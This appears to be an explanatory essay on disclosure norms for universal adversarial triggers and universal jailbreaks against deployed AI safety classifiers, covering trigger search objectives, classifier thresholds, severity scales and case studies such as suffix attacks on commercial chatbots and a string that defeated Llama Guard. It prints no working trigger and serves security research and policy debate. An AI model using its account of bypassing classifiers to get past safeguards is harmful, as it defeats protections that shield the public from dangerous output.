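# Should Universal Adversarial Triggers Be Published? Disclosure Norms for Attacks on Deployed Safety Classifiers

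## What a universal trigger is and what it means to publish one

A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed piece of text that makes a classifier err on most of the inputs it is added to. A safety classifier is a model that reads the requests people send to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anyone could copy a universal trigger to get past a safety classifier in public use, and the company that runs the classifier could use the same text to test it and train it to resist the attack. Researchers disagree about whether someone who finds such a trigger should keep it private, publish it in full, or tell the company first and publish later.

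People in computer security have had this argument about ordinary software flaws, and most of the vocabulary comes from that field. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal by university researchers for a common way to report flaws in AI systems, traces the practice of telling the vendor first back over three decades. How well that practice suits classifiers depends a good deal on how they work.

### How a safety classifier works

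Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the training leaves gaps, so they add further checks around the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the model's own refusals, safety classifiers, and detection of misuse after it happens as safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a large set of jailbreaks (prompting techniques that defeat a system's safeguards) on the company's model, Claude. The model alone blocked 14% of the attempts, and adding classifiers raised this to 95%.

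Their design has an input classifier, which scores the request, and an output classifier, which estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, also from Anthropic, in which the classifier reads the answer together with the request, since some answers look harmless without it. To save money, this version scores every exchange with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The system can tolerate fairly frequent errors from the cheap classifier because that classifier refuses nothing by itself.

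Some systems leave the decision to block to the developers who use them. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes a service that returns a flag and a set of scores for both the request and the answer. The guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy.

Whoever makes the decision has to choose a threshold $\tau$, and the system blocks a text $x$ whenever its score $s(x) \geq \tau$. Lowering $\tau$ keeps everything already blocked and also blocks every text that scores between the new threshold and the old one. Unless the classifier separates harmful from harmless texts perfectly, these additional texts include some of each, and the harmless ones become false positives. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on one collection of real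 multi-turn conversations, and then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

Making a classifier stricter can greatly increase refusals. An early prototype, which Sharma and colleagues tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public site. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. These figures do not isolate the effect of the threshold, because the later version also had better training data and covered only chemical weapons, while the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On the prototype's wider range of topics, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their newest system.

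Developers sometimes accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block anyway. The margin gives some protection against bypasses, which are inputs or techniques that get prohibited content past a classifier. A weak bypass may unlock only requests in the margin and nothing dangerous. But the margin also blocks legitimate users' requests. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

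### One text for many inputs

An ordinary adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered until the classifier gets it wrong. Each input needs its own alteration. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked whether one alteration could work for all inputs, and named the resulting texts universal adversarial triggers.

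The difference shows in the objective. Let $F$ be a classifier, $x$ a harmful request, $y$ its correct label ("harmful"), and $[t; x]$ the request with a text $t$ placed in front. Let $\ell$ be the error, 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The attacker with a single request in mind wants

$$t^*_x = \arg\max_t \; \ell\big(F([t; x]),\, y\big),$$

and gets a different text for each $x$. The universal attacker wants

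$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\ell\big(F([t; x]),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where the expectation is an average over many requests drawn from a collection $D$. No $x$ remains on the left-hand side: one text has to do for all of them. Wallace and colleagues write the objective the other way round, as minimising a loss towards the label the attacker wants, and they use a graded loss in place of the 0-or-1 count. With only two labels the aim is the same.

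Suppose a filter blocks 98 of 100 harmful requests, so its average error on them is 0.02. If an attacker puts the same text $t$ in front of each request and the filter then blocks only 10, its average error rises to 0.90. An attack fitted to one blocked request would get that request through and leave the other 97 blocked. The text $t$ still counts as universal although it fails on 10 requests, since "universal" means most inputs, not all. The 100 requests should be ones the attacker did not use to find $t$, because a text can work because of quirks in the examples used to find it. Wallace and colleagues therefore built their triggers on one part of their data and tested them on another.

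Ninety requests that pass the filter also may not produce ninety harmful answers. The language model behind the filter may still refuse, and a classifier that checks only the answer does not receive the trigger as input. The developer can also lower the threshold. If the trigger reduces the scores of most harmful requests from about 0.9 to about 0.3, a threshold of 0.25 would catch many of them again, but it would also block every harmless request that scores above 0.25.

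In 2019, Wallace and colleagues attacked research models that were not being used as safeguards, including one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative and one that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Adding three words to positive reviews cut the review classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. On sentence pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, a one-word trigger cut accuracy from roughly 90% to under 1%. Wallace and colleagues recognized the security risk that people could distribute a trigger widely and that recipients could use it without access to the model's internals, but they still printed the triggers and released their code.

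Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, did much the same a year later with triggers that read more like ordinary English. They also released their code, likened this to hackers exposing software bugs in public, and noted that they had attacked no real-world system. This last point is important because readers can do very little harm with a trigger against a film-review classifier in a laboratory. The early habit of publishing everything is therefore weak evidence about what to do with a trigger against a filter that blocks, for example, instructions for a chemical weapon.

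### Universal triggers and universal jailbreaks

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns universal jailbreaks, which are broader than a fixed text. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in some domain and draws out detailed harmful information. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's testing of frontier models, Davies compares it to a recipe, which can produce different wording each time. A universal jailbreak also has to defeat the whole system, including the model's refusals, whereas a universal trigger in the strict sense only has to make one classifier err.

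Universal triggers and universal jailbreaks are also measured differently. For a trigger, researchers report the average error over many inputs, as in the invented example. For a universal jailbreak, testers fix a short list of forbidden questions and count how many the attack answers in useful detail. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions, and Cunningham and colleagues used eight. Anthropic also distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock a single harmful behaviour, and from minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin.

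The meaning of "trigger" has changed. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) uses the word for fixed texts that overcome a language model's own refusals, with no separate classifier involved. It finds that these texts often fail on models other than the one used to create them.

Findings about universal jailbreaks may therefore not fully apply to triggers. A developer who knows a fixed text can block that exact text, but an attacker can put a method into new words. However, using a method may take considerable skill, while anyone can paste in a fixed text.

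### What a finder can publish

A publication can reveal an attack in more or less detail. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has passed reports of software flaws between finders and vendors since 1988. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that some software disclosures only warn of a general weakness, while others include a "proof of concept", a worked example of the attack. Disclosure of a universal trigger can be divided into four levels.

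| What the finder publishes | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Assurance that a search can succeed | A reason to distrust the classifier and press for a fix |
| Its general mechanism | A much narrower search | Enough to look for the same weakness in other classifiers |
| The search method or code | Fresh triggers, given skill and computing power | A test to repeat on every new version, and a supply of training examples |
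| The working trigger | A bypass to copy, for as long as it works | Proof of the claim, and an exact text to block or test |

A working trigger is the easiest thing to misuse when first published, but the developer can add it to a blocklist, whereas an attacker can keep using search code to find replacements. How useful the code is to an attacker depends on the target. The method of Wallace and colleagues requires access to a model's inner workings. Attackers have that access to classifiers anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, which Meade and colleagues used to grade their results. If a classifier runs only on a company's servers, the attacker has to find a trigger on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on a system it was not made for.

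With a universal jailbreak, the second and fourth rows can overlap. If the attack is a method, a clear description of the mechanism may be most of what a competent person needs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, already public techniques. Withholding the exact prompt protects less in such a case than it would for a trigger made of meaningless words, which nobody is likely to guess.

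In July 2026, Anthropic released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, which offers a rough way to compare publication with the other factors that make a bypass dangerous. The scale scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A public technique gets the full score for ease of obtaining, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Publication leaves the other three scores roughly unchanged. A jailbreak that gives no capability beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, whether or not it is public.

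The developer can get everything in the defender's column from a private report. Publication also reaches the other defenders: rival companies with similar classifiers, academic researchers, and customers deciding whether to rely on the product.

### Who learns first, and when

Disclosure involves two separate choices, one about how much to reveal and the other about when and to whom. Partial publication limits how much is revealed. The finder announces that the bypass exists, or how it works in general, but withholds the working trigger. CERT/CC calls this limited disclosure and says it is usually meant to slow attackers down until a fix is in place.

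In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, including the working trigger, without waiting for a fix. According to CERT/CC, the vendor typically gets less than a day's warning, or none.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports privately to the developer, the two agree on a date, and publication follows a fix or the agreed deadline. This process does not determine how much they publish. CERT/CC says the parties usually publish limited details at that point, but may agree to publish everything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar approach for AI, in which full prompts and harmful outputs stay private, but researchers may describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed. "Responsible disclosure" is an older term with a similar meaning, but CERT/CC considers it too vague.

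An embargo is a period during which the parties agree not to disclose a flaw. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, allows for a fixed term, a minimum or maximum, or a default that the parties can renegotiate. It also cautions that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk. Attackers may find the flaw independently (rediscovery), and a leak becomes more likely as more parties learn of it. *FLARE-AI* points out that universal vulnerabilities often affect several models or providers. This makes the risk of a leak worse for AI, because each developer who needs the report becomes another party to the embargo.

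"Fix" is the least settled of these terms. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers when the people running the software cannot remedy it. For ordinary software, they usually remedy it by installing a patch. A company that hosts its own classifier can change it for every user at once, and until it does, users can do very little. Old copies of a downloadable classifier, however, stay in use. The change may range from blocking one text to retraining the classifier, so a finder who agrees to wait for "a fix" needs to know which the developer means.

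## The case for withholding a working trigger

Withholding a working trigger means keeping its exact text from the public. The finder can still give the text to the developer or announce that a bypass exists. The main argument for withholding is that finding a trigger takes skill, access and computing power, while copying one takes none of these. Publishing the text therefore lets anyone who reads it bypass the classifier, which only a few specialists could do before.

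### The effort of finding and the effort of copying

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some idea of the work needed to find a universal jailbreak. In a public challenge against an earlier version of the company's classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight prohibited questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who takes 50 hours.

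Specialists have become faster since then. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack in February 2026 and found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April after six hours of testing. But the speed of a government team that attacks frontier models professionally is weak evidence about how long an amateur would need.

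An amateur who has the text of a universal trigger can use it immediately and reuse it for other requests. CNAS gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any forbidden request, including those about cyberattacks or chemical weapons. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, reports in *JEF Framework Expansion* that attackers use the same technique across requests about drugs, weapons and biological threats. It bases this on a year of submissions, so the pattern may reflect what bounty hunters try more than what criminals do.

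One trigger may also work in many products. Anthropic offers its Fable 5 model through its chatbot, coding tool and developer platform, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the same classifier protects all of these, a trigger that defeats it in one also defeats it in the others, including products that outside companies have built on the model.

This argument is much stronger for a fixed text than for a method. In Anthropic's challenge, people who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three hours of active work to answer the last one. The sixth question took them at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader. Someone who only reads a description of their method would presumably need longer. Their answers were usually less detailed than those of a model without safeguards, partly because people moved on as soon as an answer passed.

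The harm a published trigger can do also depends on how long it works. Anthropic assumes that a person with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If both are right, a trigger that the developer blocks within days would be of limited use for such a project. But people can save answers, and Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out without the model. It also rates its protection lower against threats that need only a little guidance. These may include some cyberattacks, since a single working exploit can be enough.

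Even with these qualifications, Anthropic considers publicly known universal jailbreaks the most important threat to its safeguards, ahead of jailbreaks that attackers find themselves or buy, and ahead of theft of the model.

### Whether the norms of software security carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that the software practice of publishing flaws after warning the vendor may not suit AI. This practice is routine among software researchers, and people who favour publication often cite it. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, a language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security: attackers would build their own model anyway, defenders needed to study the attack, and secrecy does not work.

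Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on facts about software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Software flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may well have found the flaw themselves. Flaws in locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that people could misuse would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

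Their main reason does not apply directly to safety classifiers. They were thinking of cases such as criminals who cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive an employee over the telephone. Nobody can patch people's trust in familiar voices, but a developer can retrain a classifier. Their factors are therefore worth considering one at a time.

On the attacker's side, they ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from each other. They call this "counterfactual possession". Anthropic says software flaws are generally easier to discover than jailbreaks, which would make withholding more useful for classifiers than for software. However, that is a developer's view of its own safeguards, and the six-hour result suggests the difference is shrinking for experts.

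They also ask whether attackers could apply what they read. Publication helps most those who are able to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. If $N$ people want to misuse a system, a share $a$ of them could apply the publication and a share $f$ could have found a bypass on their own, then publication adds at most

$$N(a - f)$$

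people who can get past the classifier. Suppose 1,000 people want to do so and ten could find a trigger themselves. If the finder describes a method that 100 of them have the skill to use, publication adds up to 90 people. If the finder prints a text that anyone can paste in, it adds up to 990. Shevlane and Dafoe call the second situation the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's code. A working trigger fits it almost perfectly.

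A private report gives the developer everything it needs, so the developer does not need the trigger to be published. Publication could still bring in more people to work on a solution, but if the classifier runs only on the company's servers, outsiders can suggest a fix but cannot install it.

The remaining factors are whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to distribute. On both, a hosted classifier looks much like ordinary software. Anthropic tested retraining on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked its classifiers. It used a language model to write variations on the earlier attacks, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later ones. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and another one or two hours to evaluate, though putting it into service could add days. Once in service,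 the new classifier protects every user of the hosted system.

This experiment also bears on Shevlane and Dafoe's warning that attackers can learn to evade systems that detect AI misuse. They cite work on Grover, a model that generates fake news. When its makers removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many such articles. A safety classifier is also a detector and has the same problem, but Anthropic's result suggests that a developer can produce the extra training examples from attacks it already has, without needing the public to supply them.

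Retraining is still a less clean remedy than a patch, because it can make a classifier block more harmless requests. In the same experiment, the retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in one set of difficult biology questions, up from 17.9%. In June 2026, Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier against one reported technique. The new version blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. For attacks that expose a fundamental weakness, the company expects to need new kinds of defence, which could take weeks or months.

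A developer also cannot expect to reach the end of the list. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners, describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not mean that any particular trigger will survive retraining.

The claim that AI flaws are harder to patch is weak for a single fixed text used against a hosted classifier. It is stronger for general attack methods, and strongest for classifiers that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot replace those copies. For hosted classifiers, withholding a trigger mainly helps during the days or weeks before a fix, which is a reason to delay publication more than a reason never to publish.

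Shevlane and Dafoe also limited their analysis to security. They left out the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, and said these could outweigh harm to security.

### What publication does to a severity score

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, released after a dispute with the US government over a Fable 5 jailbreak, puts the argument for withholding into numbers. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

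A rater adds up the scores on the four axes. As an example, a hypothetical trigger gets nearly all prohibited hacking requests past one company's classifier, and the model then gives answers that speed up even expert attackers. The table scores this trigger twice, first as a secret that a trusted reporter shares only with the developer and then as public text. The letters $b$, $e$ and $d$ stand for points on the scale, and $d$ is the full score for discoverability.

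| Axis | What it measures | Confidential | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or attack types it works on | $b$ | $b$ |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | $e$ | $e$ |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 | $d$ |
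| Sum | | $4 + b + e$ | $4 + b + e + d$ |

Anthropic scores ease of weaponization from the point at which the attacker already has the technique, so publication does not change that score. Publication therefore adds exactly $d$ points to the sum. Anthropic assigns each level to a band of sums, so the extra points raise the level only if they move the sum into a higher band. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the top of Anthropic's scale includes a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

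A technique that is very easy to find gets the highest score for discoverability even if nobody has published it. The draft does not specify how to score a technique that is easy to find but that a trusted reporter is keeping secret, which fits the descriptions of both the highest and lowest scores. People disagree most about whether withholding helps in this case.

Raters may also set the final level above the sum, for example when the developer has no prospect of a fix, but not below it. A confidential trigger that exploits a deep weakness could therefore end up at the same level as a published one.

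The scale also gives an impatient researcher a reason to publish. Anthropic proposes to use the severity rating to decide how to respond to a jailbreak, and its 2025 safeguards report already listed public availability as a factor in how and when it responds. A researcher who withholds a jailbreak lowers the danger but may also lower the priority of the fix. Giving unpublished jailbreaks lower priority makes sense for a company with limited staff.

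CNAS proposed a similar four-part assessment in late June 2026, shortly before Anthropic's draft appeared. One axis, "diffusion", describes how many people can obtain or reproduce a jailbreak. It runs from a single sophisticated team, to moderately capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique, and finally to an openly published prompt. CNAS treats the last two as separate steps, which supports the view that a researcher who explains a technique but withholds the prompt does less harm than one who publishes both.

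0DIN's scale has no place for publication. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

$$\text{JEF} = 10\,(0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,Q)$$

Here $V$ is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, $M$ is the share of tested models it affects, $R$ is the share of subjects it works on, and $Q$ is the average quality of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the invented trigger works on one vendor of five, four models of ten and every subject tested, with a quality of 0.8. Its score is $10\,(0.05 + 0.06 + 0.3 + 0.24) = 6.5$. Posting the trigger on a public forum would not change this score.

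Publication can change this score only indirectly. If it prompts the vendor to block the trigger on all four models, the score falls to zero. If readers find that the trigger also works on other vendors' models, the score rises. 0DIN designed the formula to rank techniques by their reach and the danger of their output, and the number of people who know a technique doesn't matter for that ranking. But a researcher who used the score to decide whether to publish would be ignoring that number, which is the main thing publication changes.

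Neither scale shows that published triggers cause more harm in practice, though Anthropic's draft reflects a judgement that they would. Resilient Cyber compares the draft with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 severity score for software flaws, and warns that CVSS does not consider whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Partly for this reason, CISA has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS. Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a model that can act by itself on an organisation's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It adds that AI companies would be helping to write the scale that others use to judge their products.

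### Rediscovery

One objection is that secrecy protects people only until someone else finds a bypass, which could be any working trigger, not necessarily the same one. If a classifier has hundreds of them, hiding one achieves little. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the model was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should consider all wrongdoers, not only the most capable. In the example above, ten people can find a trigger without help, but withholding it still keeps it from the other 990. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another researcher will publish soon anyway. If everyone reasons this way, everyone publishes, so they want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should make.

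This reply holds only if the ten keep their triggers to themselves. If one of them posts a trigger online, the 990 have it too. The reply is also based on the number of people denied a trigger, not on the harm they would do. If the ten most skilled attackers would do most of the damage, withholding the text from the rest prevents less than half of it.

Anthropic argues that secret discoveries should matter less than public ones. The company can start on a fix once it learns of a jailbreak, so an attacker working alone would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters, hired testers and people who post jailbreaks for fun. Someone selling a jailbreak would need customers who did not report it for the reward. This is plausible, but it works only if finders tell the developer. A researcher who tells nobody leaves the flaw open for the next person to find. Rediscovery is therefore a serious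 objection to complete silence, but a much weaker one to a private report followed by a quick fix.

Withholding also has the advantage of being reversible, since a researcher can publish a trigger later but cannot take back one that is already public. In the meantime, the danger may fall as other tools catch up, even if the classifier never improves. Anthropic measures a jailbreak's capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. Its example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

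### Checking a finding that nobody can see

The other serious objection is that outsiders cannot check a finding without seeing the trigger, so a researcher can exaggerate a bypass or a company can play it down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers listen to reports from Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them, but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Researchers with fewer contacts at these companies are unlikely to have more influence.

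Supporters of withholding can reply that someone other than the public could do the checking. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, rate their severity and authorise any public disclosure. This would allow independent checking without publishing the trigger. But everyone else would have to trust the agencies, which may be a lot to ask of researchers and companies in other countries.

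Publishing a trigger is a less reliable way to let readers check an attack than it seems, at least for hosted classifiers. Readers can confirm that the trigger works only while it still does, which is also when it is most dangerous. After the developer changes the classifier, a reader who finds that the trigger fails cannot tell whether it ever worked, unless somebody kept the old version or a record of the tests.

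## The case for publishing triggers in full

People who favour publishing working triggers believe that a classifier is insecure if it works only while the trigger is secret, and that hiding the text leaves the danger in place. They also argue that other researchers need the exact text to reproduce a result and test their own defences. In their view, customers deserve to know that a filter they depend on fails, public embarrassment makes companies fix flaws, and skilled attackers may already have the trigger. These arguments often appear together, but several of them justify publishing much less than the trigger.

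### Defences that do not depend on secrecy

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Security researchers have since extended this principle far beyond ciphers. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) examine what it means for AI. They concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this because it gives the owner a false sense of security. They also argue that the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not the particular attack somebody found, so hiding the attack leaves the flaw for others to find.

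For a safety classifier, Kerckhoffs's principle means that the developer should assume attackers know how the classifier works and test it on that basis. A classifier that one fixed text can defeat fails this test, whether or not anyone publishes the text. But Kerckhoffs was advising the designers of ciphers, and his advice does not cover what someone who breaks a cipher should do with the result. A classifier also has nothing as easy to replace as a cipher's key, which users can change if the enemy gets hold of it.

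Hall and colleagues do not think Kerckhoffs's principle requires disclosing every detail of a system. They also report that security researchers generally prefer disclosure in stages to immediate full disclosure. The principle is therefore a good reason to publish how a classifier works, and probably the general mechanism of an attack on it, but a poor reason to publish a working trigger.

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give the first formal model of the claim that secrecy makes systems less secure. Researchers who would report a flaw and attackers who would exploit it each choose whether to examine an open system, a closed one or neither. A closed system costs more to examine, for example because its owner hides how it works or might sue. The first person to find a flaw wins, and person $i$ wins with probability

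$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)},$$

where $s_i$ is the person's skill, $w$ increases with skill, and the sum covers everyone who examines the same system. Attackers usually gain more from winning than researchers do.

Suppose five equally skilled people are considering whether to search a closed system for flaws, so each would have a one-in-five chance of finding one first. Being first is worth 5 to a researcher and 50 to an attacker, so their expected gains are 1 and 10. If searching takes effort equivalent to 2, only the attackers will search. Park and Park prove that, when enough people are searching, an attacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

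The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning researchers can examine the open system at no cost, which is not quite true when an attack needs a lot of computing power. More importantly, the benefit in the model comes from researchers who find a flaw and get it fixed, and nobody publishes an exploit. The model supports letting outsiders examine classifiers, but they could report their findings privately.

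### Triggers for classifiers that nobody relied on

Song and colleagues compared releasing their natural-looking triggers to exposing software bugs, and wanted others to develop better defences. Developers could learn from their results that filtering out gibberish is not enough. Earlier triggers were strings of rare words, which a simple filter could catch. The words in one of them had an average frequency of 14 in a set of film reviews, against 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews. Human raters judged reviews and other texts to be natural 44% of the time when they contained one of Song and colleagues' triggers, 23% with the older kind, and 83% with no trigger. One of the new triggers, eight words long, still cut a classifier's accuracy on negative reviews from about 83% to under 9%.

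Printing these triggers had a scientific use too, since readers could judge for themselves whether they sounded natural.

The comparison with software bugs is weaker. Hackers usually expose bugs in products that people are using, so publication puts users at risk and pressures the vendor. Song and colleagues attacked no real-world system, so their release did neither. If the target is a safety filter in public use, publication still helps defenders, but readers can also use the published trigger to bypass the filter.

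A researcher could often avoid this problem by demonstrating the attack on a research classifier and printing only those triggers. Some risk remains because triggers can transfer between classifiers. When Song and colleagues tried triggers made for one type of classifier on another, accuracy fell by 14% to 51%. The researcher would therefore need to check that a trigger fails on deployed systems before printing it.

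### What Zou and colleagues disclosed

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, attacked products in public use. They ran an automatic search on downloadable models to find text that made the models comply when added to the end of a request. They then pasted the same suffixes into commercial chatbots. When they tried several suffixes on each of 388 harmful requests, at least one worked for 87% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. The suffixes mainly overcame the models' own refusals, though the team suspected that Claude's chat interface also had a separate filter.

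Before publishing, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but the companies had little time to respond. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the team told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier in the same week. In a talk titled *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, team member Kolter (2023) said they had told the companies "a little bit beforehand".

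"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" was released on 27 July 2023, along with its search code and a test set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. The paper is less consistent about the triggers. Its ethics statement says it is important to disclose the research "in full", but another passage says the paper avoids quoting full prompts to reduce harm. Some complete suffixes still appear in the appendix, in pictures of the chatbots' answers. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that the researchers held back others to prevent misuse. They also cut detailed dangerous instructions from the sample answers in the main text.

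This was close to full disclosure, but the companies got a short warning and the public did not get every trigger. Holding back some suffixes mainly kept them from people who could not run the code.

Zou and colleagues justified publishing by saying that their techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually have found them. Because people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks, they thought the additional harm was small "for the time being". They expected the danger to grow as people let language models act more on their own, and they wanted to make the risk clear. They also expected the printed examples to stop working, because they had told the companies about the attacks. In their slides, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues add that a chatbot saying mean things "isn't that harmful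 at this point".

Most of these reasons concern the method. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for the point that others would have found the method anyway. Kolter gives an example of how little effort the search can take once the code exists. Meta released Llama Guard, the downloadable safety classifier, in December 2023, and later that day Kolter's team found a fixed string that made it label any request safe. According to Kolter, Meta said it had not been trying to prevent this kind of attack.

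OpenAI thanked the researchers for disclosing the attacks and said it was working to make its models more robust. Anthropic said there was "more work to be done", and Google said it would keep improving the guardrails in Bard, its chatbot. Knight (2023) reported in WIRED that each company had blocked the published attacks but had not found a general defense. Kolter sent WIRED new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said the team had thousands more.

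TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* also reported that most providers had blocked the attack, but that there was no guarantee they would block variants. Kolter later guessed that the companies had only added a rule to catch the exact string printed in a news article, because so many people were trying it. He also thought, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had briefly added a moderation model to ChatGPT that autumn and removed it because it interfered with normal use.

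If his first guess is right, publication quickly led the companies to block a text but not to fix the weakness. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison was still wondering on his blog whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack, and thought its newer classifiers might be relevant. Anthropic acknowledged in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026) that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

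### A developer that published its own weakness

In April 2024, Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, a jailbreak that worked on its own models and those of its rivals. It fills a very long prompt with examples of the behaviour that the model should refuse. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) showed that the technique worked on the most widely used closed models and became predictably more effective as the number of examples grew.

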